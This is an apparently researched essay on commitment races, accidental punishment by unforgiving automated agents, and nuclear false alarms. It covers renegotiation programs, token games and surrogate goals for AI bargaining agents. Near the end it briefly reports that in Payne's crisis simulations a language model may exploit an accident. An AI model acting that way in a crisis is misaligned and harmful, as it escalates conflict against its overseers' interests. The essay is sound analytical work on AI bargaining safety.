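Players can also end up in conflict because each tries to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, even when the other side created the situation by behaving badly. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it learns about if resisting would leave it worse off. Other agents can exploit this by committing before it does, so each has a reason to commit quickly.

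Committing "first" here means committing before learning, or working out, what the other agent has committed to, which need not be earlier by the clock. An agent that thinks for longer may predict the other's demand and then find it best to give in. To avoid this, an agent may choose its own demand after very little thought. If both agents do this, they may lock in demands that are disastrous together.

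This argument is weaker for agents that refuse to reward threats. If an agent would reject an unfair demand even when doing so leaves it worse off, the other side gains nothing by committing to one early. But the two sides may disagree about what is fair, and then each may see the other's refusal as an aggressive demand.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem* (2025) originally argued that an agent could easily escape the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author withdrew that claim in April 2025 after finding a potentially fatal flaw. An agent may not be able to think clearly about what to commit to without imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

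A waiting period could help with the simpler races, in which one side observes the other's commitment. Each side would publish its program, see the other's, and have a fixed time to withdraw before both programs became binding. This would give the players a chance to discover that their demands were incompatible. They might still compete to be the last to withdraw, but the delay wouldn't weaken the punishment for a later defection, because the chance to renegotiate would end before play began.

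## Does code that cannot forgive make accidental punishment worse?

If a threat deters perfectly, nobody deviates on purpose, so only accidents, such as a faulty sensor or a software bug, trigger punishment. Both sides know this. They have the usual reasons to cancel a punishment that hurts them both, and neither has done anything to deserve it.

Most alarms can be false even if deterrence is imperfect. Suppose each period has a 1% chance of a real defection and, if nobody defects, a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%.

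But the players can't excuse every alarm on these grounds. A real defection sets off the same alarm, and if the other player always accepted the excuse that it was an accident, a player could defect without being punished.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed accidental punishment in cartels. Their firms see only the market price, so they can't tell secret cheating from weak demand. A low enough price starts a price war that lasts for a set time. Every firm can work out that nobody cheated, but they fight the war anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. If the firms could talk, they would want to call off the war, but owners who have handed their decisions to unchangeable code can't call it off.

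### The cost of false alarms

Suppose two such programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperate until an alarm sounds. A defection always sets off the alarm. In a period when nobody defects, a false alarm occurs with probability ε. The programs can't distinguish real alarms from false ones. After any alarm, they forgive with probability r, using a random draw that both can see, and otherwise defect forever.

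Let V be a player's average payoff when nobody defects on purpose. The player gets 2 today, and cooperation survives into the next period with probability 1 − ε(1 − r), because it ends only if a false alarm occurs and the programs don't forgive it. After it ends, both players get 0. Therefore

V = 2(1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε(1 − r))V,

which gives

V = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − ε(1 − r))).

A player who defects gets 3 today and certainly sets off the alarm, so cooperation survives only with probability r. Defecting is worth 3(1 − δ) + δrV, and the threat deters when this is no more than V:

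V(1 − δr) ≥ 3(1 − δ).

The table uses δ = 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Alarms forgiven (r) | Average time until an accidental breakdown | Value of cooperating (V) | Value of defecting | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 periods | 1.38 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 50% | 40 periods | 1.63 | 1.03 | Yes |
| 90% | 200 periods | 1.91 | 1.85 | Yes |
| 95% | 400 periods | 1.96 | 1.97 | No |
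| 100% | Never | 2.00 | 2.10 | No |

Each player loses almost a third of the value of cooperation when the code never forgives. Forgiving 90% of alarms recovers most of this loss and still deters. Deterrence fails once the code forgives about 94% of alarms, which is almost the same limit as when there are no false alarms.

Patience usually helps cooperation, but it makes unforgiving code more harmful. At δ = 0.99, V is only 0.34 if the programs never forgive, because patient players care about the distant future, when cooperation has almost certainly broken down.

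A punishment that hurts both players equally makes some loss unavoidable. Let L be the loss from an alarm, measured in today's payoffs. Defecting earns a player 1 more and raises the chance of an alarm from ε to 1, so deterrence requires (1 − ε)L ≥ 1. Honest players still lose εL per period on average, which is at least ε/(1 − ε). At a false alarm rate of 5%, this is about 0.053, so V can't exceed about 1.947, however patient the players are.

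### Why fixed code need not be harsh

Free renegotiation pushes r to 1, because both players prefer to forgive after every alarm. Fixed code can hold r at 90%, punishing one alarm in ten on average, because the owners choose the rate before play begins and can't change it when a draw calls for punishment.

How hard code is to change therefore doesn't determine how harshly it punishes. A program that forgives 90% of alarms can be just as hard to change as one that plays grim trigger.

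When the code does not forgive, the owners will still regret having fixed it. Returning to cooperation would then be worth about 19 in total to each of them, and both may be sure that the alarm was false. If they can override the code in such cases, a defector can expect them to override it again. The owners must also be unable to repeat the random draw until they like the result.

People often forgive in games with mistakes, even when no code makes them. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's actual move sometimes differed from the one they chose. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies didn't retaliate after the first defection. In a related experiment by Rand and Fudenberg, players could see what their partner had intended to do. Most responded only to intentions, and they cooperated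 about as much as players in games without mistakes. Much of the harm from accidental defections therefore seems to come from players not knowing whether a defection was intended.

Real cartels also seem to avoid endless accidental punishments. The economic historian Margaret Levenstein studied six price wars in the American bromine industry and attributed two of them, both short and mild, to firms' difficulty in monitoring each other. The firms may have planned limited punishments, or they may have begun a harsher punishment and then agreed to stop.

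### Accidental penance

A false alarm does less damage if it triggers penance instead of permanent defection. Suppose the alarm is equally likely to accuse either player, the penance lasts one period, and no new alarm sounds during it. The accused player gets −1 instead of 2, and the other gets 3 instead of 2. Together they lose 2, and then cooperation resumes.

At δ = 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 5%, V is about 1.96 even if the programs never forgive, slightly better than the best the players could get from a punishment that hurts both equally. The threat still works because defecting is worth only about 1.80.

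However, talking would not save an innocent player from penance, because the other player gains from the penance even when both know the alarm was false.

Penance also gives players a reason to cause false alarms. If every false alarm accused player 1, player 1's average payoff would be about 1.87 and player 2's about 2.04, so player 2 would be better off with a faulty detector than a perfect one. Under permanent defection, neither player would want a false alarm.

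### Punishments that nobody can undo

In a long price war, the firms may discover the mistake and stop. Suppose an alarm sets off permanent defection at δ = 0.9, but an investigation clears both players after two periods. By then each has lost 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. If the defection never ended, each would lose 20, assuming no further alarms were possible. If the punishment is irreversible, the investigation can't reduce that loss.

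A threat of very large punishment can be worse than no threat. This can't happen with permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which leaves the players with 0, the same as they would get without cooperation. But suppose the punishment ends the relationship and costs each player 10,000. If the code never forgives, the players are better off with the threat only if 2 > 0.9 × ε × 10,000, which means false alarms must occur less than once in 4,500 periods.

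Nearly all of this punishment is unnecessary for deterrence, since a defector gains only 1. The code could forgive all but about one alarm in 9,000 and still deter defection. A designer who makes the punishment both enormous and certain therefore accepts a much greater risk of accidental punishment than deterrence requires.

### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Nuclear forces combine large, irreversible punishments with warning systems that often make mistakes. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences that officers held to assess possible threats to North America in the eighteen months to June 1980, or about one every four days. Only four warnings led to a conference of more senior officials, and one of these concerned real Soviet missiles launched during training. No warning had ever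 led to the highest conference, which would have included the president.

One of the four occurred on 9 November 1979, when a test scenario of a Soviet attack entered the live computer system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one resembled an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles.

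In a report attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's display had shown more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars had detected none. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some data directly from the sensors. They noticed the contradiction within a minute, and a conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

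Brown concluded that people could override the computer's mistakes. But according to a heading in a collection from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of investigation that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

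Human discretion mattered in a different way on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several missile launches from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Petrov doubted the report because the visual picture didn't confirm the launches, a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and a real one would have involved far more missiles. Petrov also knew the new system was unreliable. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

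Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information." Staff at the several command centres between Petrov and the leadership would probably have recognised the mistake too. If they hadn't, the leaders' most serious immediate step would have been a preliminary command, which made it possible to send a launch order but didn't launch anything. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

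A program with suitable rules could also have avoided accidental retaliation in both cases. In 1979, a program that fired whenever NORAD's display showed an attack would have fired, but one that also required confirmation from the radars would not have. In 1983, a computer following the Soviet rule of waiting for explosions would not have launched either. Petrov's judgment is harder to replace because he also considered the political situation and the system's poor record, neither of which its designers had included in the calculation.

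### Correlated alarms

Requiring two sensors to agree can make false alarms much rarer, but only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a false alarm rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong in only 0.25% of periods. At δ = 0.9, even code that never forgives gives each player a payoff of 1.96, compared with 1.38 when it relies on one sensor.

Now suppose that a shared fault affects both sensors in 1% of periods, and that each also has a separate 4% chance of error. Each sensor is still wrong about 5% of the time, but both are now wrong at once in about 1.2% of periods, and V falls to 1.81. Designers who test each sensor alone won't notice the difference.

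Hart and Goldwater traced the American false alerts of June 1980 to one faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

The officers soon realised that the numbers were wrong, partly because different command posts were receiving different ones. If the chip had sent every post the same false but plausible numbers, comparing screens would have been less useful, though the officers would still have had the direct sensor data, which showed no missiles. An AI system that interpreted the data for every command post could mislead them all with the same convincing mistake, unless they also had information that didn't pass through it.

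People didn't stop every automatic step. Because the procedure was already under way, one American command plane in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Both responses could be reversed, so the repeated mistake did little damage.

Differences between people can also prevent a shared error from spreading. Podvig describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. If thirty copies of the same program had accepted the order as valid, they would all have gone on alert.

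The same applies to AI agents that many owners use. If 1,000 pairs of unforgiving programs each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per period, about 50 pairs will stop cooperating in the first period. If the false alarms instead come from a single shared fault with the same 5% chance, nothing may happen for many periods, and then every relationship may end at once. The expected number of failures in the first period is the same, but a lost partner is harder to replace when everyone else has lost theirs too.

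### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders. Blair described how it worked in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station part of the codes needed to launch missiles. Equipment there would check for nuclear explosions nearby and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If it detected both, it would send a launch order to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and transmit the order to the missiles below.

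Blair reported that a small team still had to carry out some mechanical procedures. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a more automatic system in a 1992 interview. In notes published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that light, radioactivity and pressure would set it off and nobody had to push a button. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* draws on the account of Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, and reports that Perimeter wasn't completely automatic.

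According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but that it did not win enough support from the leaders and never operated. Someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch. The documents are stronger evidence about what the leaders approved than Korobushin's recollections are, but how much freedom the operators would have had remains unknown.

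Once the leaders were dead, no appeal could have kept Perimeter's automatic mode from retaliating. Its designers limited the danger of accidents by requiring several conditions to be met at once and by leaving it off in peacetime. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied that it was not on and was meant only for a crisis, which doesn't address what would happen if an earthquake struck during one.

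A crisis can also last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official who took part in the same interview, recalled that his department regarded the early 1980s as a crisis period. A system active only during crises might therefore have stayed on for years, when officers were especially likely to expect an attack. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

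The proposed automatic mode included a plan to notify the other side when it was switched on, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. Without such a warning, the Soviet Union would have risked an accident for little deterrence, as with a secret contract.

### When automatic systems answer each other

A false alarm can spread when two automatic systems respond to each other. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma uses a separate detector with a 5% false alarm rate, and neither program ever forgives. If one program punishes by mistake, the other detects a real defection and punishes too. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given period is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. If each program responds immediately, V falls from 1.38 to 1.07 at δ = 0.9.

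Milder programs can also get stuck retaliating. If two programs follow tit-for-tat, a single mistake makes them take turns defecting. A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it is equally likely to leave both defecting. If both programs make mistakes at the same small rate, the four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run, so each player averages (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1 per period, half the value of cooperation. This is true however rare mistakes are, because when they are rarer, it also takes longer for a new mistake to correct an earlier one.

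With nuclear weapons, a false alarm on one side could cause a real attack on the other. Blair wrote that American commanders had long held authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter looked for similar signs. If one side launched by mistake, the other side's sensors would correctly report explosions, so better sensors would not stop the response. A person might still decide not to retaliate. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders could have chosen not to respond to a single explosion if they thought it was an accident.

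Automation also leaves people less time to intervene. In 1979, officials needed almost six minutes to reject the false warning. Korobushin claimed that the Soviet system could send a launch decision from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. Fast communication is safe enough if the decision to launch is slow, but two systems that decide and act within seconds could start a war by mistake before anyone finished checking the first alarm.

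Russia's newer nuclear doctrine may leave less time to check whether an attack is real. Its 2020 version allowed for a nuclear response to reliable data about a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 change extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may still wait for explosions before responding, and use the wording mainly to make an attacker uncertain. If Russia has moved to launching on warning, false alarms are now more dangerous than they were in 1983.

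Adding an AI system that can reason about an alarm might not stop such a chain. Payne's crisis simulations showed that a language model may exploit an accident. Such a system could check more evidence than a simple trigger does, but it would also need a reason to stop when the evidence pointed to a mistake.

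## Can an agent forgive mistakes without inviting deviations?

Code that forgives nine alarms in ten can still deter, but it forgives deviations at the same rate as mistakes, and each punishment it does carry out is as damaging as before. Other designs try to reduce the damage without giving anyone a new reason to deviate. Most set the terms of forgiveness before play begins, when nobody has a deviation to excuse.

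### Renegotiation programs

The renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues design for program games have two parts. One is a default program, which the player would otherwise have submitted. The other is a rule that replaces bad outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for both players. The program runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its own default.
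2. If so, it works out which outcome the two defaults would produce against each other.
3. It applies both players' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same improvement, it plays its part in that improvement. Otherwise it plays its part in the default outcome.

This differs from the renegotiation that undermines grim trigger. The programs do it before anyone has acted, on terms that the owners can't revise.

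In the meeting game, slot 1 gives the players 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If they choose different slots, both get 0. Suppose each program's default is its owner's favourite slot, and both programs' rules replace any mismatch with slot 3. These defaults don't match, so both programs choose slot 3. If player 2's default is slot 1 instead, the defaults match. No other outcome is better for both players, so player 1 still gets 3.

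### When players prefer to renegotiate

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, each player submits the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other player, which may be wrong. Under one further assumption about those beliefs, adding a replacement rule to a default never makes a player worse off. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or its rule gives a different improvement, both programs act as they would have anyway. If both rules give the same improvement, both players do at least as well as before. Players who choose renegotiation whenever they are indifferent will therefore all use it.

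But the rules have to match. Player 1 would like to replace a mismatch with slot 1 and player 2 would like to replace it with slot 2, so their original disagreement returns. A more elaborate program therefore lets each player accept a set of improvements and picks an efficient outcome that both accept. Each player's set can depend on the other player's program, because otherwise a player who added slot 3 to keep one negotiation from failing might get slot 3 in another where the opponent would have accepted something better.

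DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with these programs, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, that payoff is 1. After a mismatch, player 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3, using lotteries where necessary. Player 2 does the reverse. The only outcome sure to be in both sets gives each player 1.

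Player 1 offers no more than 1 because player 2 could get that much by giving way completely. A more generous fallback would give player 2 a reason to refuse player 1's favourite slot.

The programs can't guarantee much more than this, even if they renegotiate over many rounds and each round must benefit both players. A player may concede only a little each round because it expects the other to concede almost everything at the end. If both do this, they finish barely above 1.

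The guarantee is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the outcome is efficient because no alternative is better for both, and the cooperator gets −1. The guaranteed minimum is therefore −1, less than the 0 from mutual defection, so the theorem does not guarantee that a deviator will be forgiven.

### Does a fallback encourage bolder demands?

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 has a 20% chance of giving way and will otherwise insist on slot 2. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 1 is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to player 1, less than the payoff of 1 from accepting slot 2. With slot 3 as a fallback, insisting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

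Player 1 therefore switches from accepting slot 2 to insisting on slot 1. A player 2 who insists on slot 2 now gets 1 instead of 3. Without the fallback, player 1 needed more than a 1 in 3 chance of success to make insisting worthwhile, but now any chance above zero is enough. Slot 3 is better for both players than the mismatch it replaces, but the mismatch arose only because player 1 expected a fallback.

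DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The agenda considers two conditions that might prevent it:

- Under participation independence, a player makes the same demand whether or not the other player takes part in the scheme.
- Under foreknowledge independence, a player makes the same demand as if they had known in advance that the other would not take part.

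When players submit their programs independently, the first condition holds automatically, because player 1 can't react to a choice that player 2 hasn't revealed. Player 1 still violates the second condition if it insists only because a fallback seems likely. Researchers have not settled whether a scheme needs the second condition to attract participants, but the meeting game suggests why player 2 might care about that condition.

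The proofs also assume that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. If two programs fail to agree on an improvement, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because a renegotiation program then behaves just like its default, so there is nothing to punish.

DiGiovanni lists two objections. First, players may fear being manipulated if they respond to the details of an opponent's code, so they might rely on a crude fact, such as whether the opponent uses renegotiation at all, and demand more from opponents who do. Second, the programs that accept sets of improvements offer their fallback to any opponent with the same kind of program, however hard it bargains, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

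DiGiovanni concludes that this program needs reworking. A player could offer the fallback only to opponents who haven't raised their demands in response to it, but according to the agenda, this repair still needs a formal check. The player would also have to verify what the opponent's program would have done in other circumstances. In some groups, as in Safronov and Strulovici's model, players may be penalised for proposing peace.

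### Choosing the terms of forgiveness

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, how forgiveness affects deterrence depends on what replaces the punishment. The table gives average payoffs from the first period onward when δ = 0.9, player 1's default defects in the first period, and player 2's default plays grim trigger.

| After the defection | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | 0.30 | −0.10 |
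| Immediate return to cooperation | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| One period of penance, then cooperation | 1.83 | 1.79 |

Replacing permanent defection with either immediate forgiveness or penance makes both players much better off. However, a player who never defects gets 2, so defecting is profitable under immediate forgiveness but not under penance.

Player 2 can submit a rule that allows only penance. If player 1's rule allows only immediate forgiveness, the rules don't match and both players defect permanently. So if player 1 plans to defect, accepting penance is better than insisting on immediate forgiveness, but not defecting is better still. This avoids the waste of grim trigger without making deviation profitable, provided that player 2 can't switch to a more generous rule later.

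### Chicken with a smaller disaster

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider people who ask representatives to play a game for them. They ask whether these people can change their instructions so that everyone does at least as well as before, without having to estimate how the representatives will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

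The substitute game that Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose for Chicken is an example. It turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5.

| | Original game: player 2 dares | Original game: player 2 swerves | New game: player 2 dares | New game: player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The change halves every payoff difference that matters to a player's choice. If the opponent dares, swerving is better by 10 in the original game and by 5 in the new one. If the opponent swerves, daring is better by 2 in the original game and by 1 in the new one. In both games, daring is better if the opponent dares with probability below 1/6, so a player who would have swerved in the original game has no new reason to dare.

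This argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way, and it applies only to players already in the dispute. If each player dares with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium with random choices, the original game is worth about 2.67 to each player and the safer one about 3.83. Someone who could get 3 by staying out would avoid the original dispute but enter the safer one. Reducing the damage can therefore encourage people to start a dispute even if it doesn't change how they behave once in it.

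The players put the new game into effect with what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each privately writes "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their answers at the same time. They have agreed in advance what each pair of answers commits them to do in the real game.

Three of the four pairs must give the players 8 in total, more than any outcome in the original table. The extra value comes from Concede, which player 2 would never choose alone. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0. Player 1 then pays player 2 an amount that depends on the answers: 3 if only player 1 wrote "dare", 5 if only player 2 did, and 4 if both wrote "swerve".

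If both wrote "dare", a lottery decides between the original disaster, worth −9 to each, and both swerving, worth 3 to each. For the lottery to be worth −2, the probability x of disaster must satisfy

−9x + 3(1 − x) = −2, which gives x = 5/12.

About 42% of clashes still end in the original disaster. After an unlucky draw, each player would gain 12 if both swerved instead, so they have reason to cancel the result.

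If the players expect to cancel, a clash is worth 3 to each. Writing "dare" is then as good as writing "swerve" against an opponent who dares, and better against one who swerves. Both players therefore have reason to dare, so the new game doesn't preserve the old one's incentives. The players need a commitment that still binds them after an unlucky draw.

The players could also do without the lottery. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study other games in which players can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. In this game, both players could swerve after a clash and each destroy 5, which would leave each with −2 for certain. Cancelling the punishment would then save each player 5 instead of 12, and they couldn't cancel it if code destroyed a deposit immediately.

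### Enforcement without readable code

A token game doesn't require either side to read the other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards by observing the players' actions. A court could enforce such a commitment, or a player who broke it could lose their reputation. Public random numbers can show that a lottery was fair.

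The example is a dispute between two countries over a sea route opened by melting ice. Each can claim the route by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −10. In the token game, a clash leads to war with probability 5/8 and otherwise to joint control, which is worth 2 to each country, so each country's average payoff from a clash is −5.5.

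The value of −5.5 doesn't fit the paper's stated rule for the game, which turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. The rule makes a clash worth −4, which an even chance of war would produce. With −5.5, the new game deters a clash somewhat more strongly than the original did. Under either number, the countries must sometimes start a war that both would rather cancel, and few courts could force them to start it.

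An outsider who profits from the punishment may enforce it more reliably. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe players who sell a contract to an outside bettor. In Chicken without the extra option, the contract pays the bettor 24 if both players write "dare", and nothing otherwise. If both write "dare", they swerve instead of colliding and each pays the bettor 12. This leaves each with 3 − 12 = −9, the same payoff as in the original collision.

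If each player dares with probability 1/6, they clash with probability 1/36, and the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split the price, so each gains about 0.33 whatever happens, and their incentives don't change.

Like the injured player during penance, the bettor would lose by forgiving. The two players can't cancel the payment by themselves, so the threat survives renegotiation between them if a court will enforce the debt. But the bettor must have no way to influence the game, because he would profit from a clash. The players also mustn't learn the price before they choose, since it would reveal how likely the bettor thinks a clash is.

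### Surrogate goals

An owner can also give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against a business. The business's agent could care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If it carries out that threat, even by mistake, the business isn't harmed.

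Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. An agent with the surrogate goal should give in to both equally often. A simple prompt was much worse at achieving this than either of the two best methods. One was to train the model further on examples. The other divided the task into three steps:

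1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat.
3. In a new context that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten version.

The new context matters because a model that has information that the threat is harmless might refuse more often. This is the same moral hazard as in the meeting game. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

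The experiment measured how the agents responded to threats, but not whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal. An owner who can edit the agent could remove the goal as soon as a rival threatened to burn money. A rival who expects this will go back to threatening the business itself.

### Delays and vetoes

Delaying punishment gives people time to discover that an alarm was false, but it also gives a deviator more time to profit. Suppose the injured player keeps cooperating during a review while the deviator keeps defecting, and permanent defection follows. If the deviator profits for n periods, counting the initial defection, their average payoff is 3(1 − δⁿ). At δ = 0.9, this is below the payoff of 2 from cooperating when n is ten or less, so the threat can still deter defection with a nine-period review. At δ = 0.5, even a one-period review makes defection profitable.

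The injured player could stop cooperating during the review, which would deny the deviator these extra gains. But if the alarm was false, each player would then lose 2 for every period of the review.

If owners can freely veto a punishment when the delay ends, they will cancel warranted punishments as readily as mistaken ones, so a veto has to depend on evidence of a mistake. DiGiovanni describes a similar danger for an AI that would withdraw its demand on finding that the other side had made an incompatible one, since the other side could exploit this by demanding more.

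Let c be the chance that a review clears an innocent player after a false alarm, and f the chance that it clears a deviator. As before, a deviation gains 1, and a punishment costs each player L, measured in today's payoffs. Deviating raises the chance of punishment from ε(1 − c) to 1 − f, so the threat deters when

L × [(1 − f) − ε(1 − c)] ≥ 1.

Honest players lose ε(1 − c)L per period on average. The table gives the smallest loss that still allows deterrence when the false alarm rate is 5%, assuming players are patient enough for a sufficiently large punishment.

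| Innocent players cleared (c) | Deviators cleared (f) | Smallest average loss per period | Highest value of cooperating (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.053 | 1.947 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.053 | 1.947 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.010 | 1.990 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.006 | 1.994 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.333 | 1.667 |

A review that clears deviators and innocent players equally often is no better than no review, because the players need a harsher punishment to make up for the vetoed ones. But a review can help even without excellent evidence. If it clears 90% of innocent players and half of deviators, it removes about four-fifths of the loss that would be unavoidable without it.

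In the last row, a deviator can fake the evidence. Someone who plans to defect can prepare an excuse, while an innocent player may have no idea what triggered the alarm. If guilty players are more convincing than innocent ones, the review leaves the players worse off than punishing after every alarm.

Evidence is more reliable when the accused doesn't control its source. In 1979, for example, a real attacker would have had to hide its missiles from the radars that contradicted NORAD's warning. A company's own records of a software fault are much easier to fake, particularly if the company could have introduced the fault deliberately. It is also easier to show that no defection took place than to show that a real one was unintentional.

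When a punishment hurts both sides, both players want the reviewer to call a real defection a mistake, so their agreement proves little and the injured player may help fake the evidence. Under penance, the injured player gains from the punishment and will challenge a weak excuse, but also has a reason to hide evidence that would clear an innocent partner. The reviewer therefore needs direct access to the data under either kind of punishment.

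A veto also requires a rule for what happens if nobody answers. If punishment requires explicit approval, an attacker can prevent it by cutting off communication, but if silence counts as approval, a broken connection can turn a false alarm into a real punishment. DiGiovanni raises a related problem with requiring human approval before an AI changes its values. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal that might limit further damage. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human.

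### What each design requires

| Design | What the players must be able to do | What could still undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation programs | Read each other's code exactly and accept a common improvement | Bolder demands by players who expect a fallback |
| Token game with a lottery | Commit jointly before the dispute and carry out an unlucky draw | Cancelling after the draw |
| Contract with an outside bettor | Enforce a debt to someone who can't influence the game | A bettor who provokes a clash |
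| Surrogate goal | Convince the other side that the agent will keep the goal | An owner who edits the agent |
| Veto based on evidence | Distinguish mistakes from deviations and refuse other requests | Fake evidence, or a reviewer who forgives freely |

Renegotiation programs are the hardest of these to use with today's AI agents, because nobody can tell how a language model will behave by reading its code. Companies whose agents trade with each other could more easily sign a court-enforceable contract and have an independent party keep the records needed for a review. They would have to agree on this before a dispute, because a company that has just defected may prefer to keep the evidence unclear.
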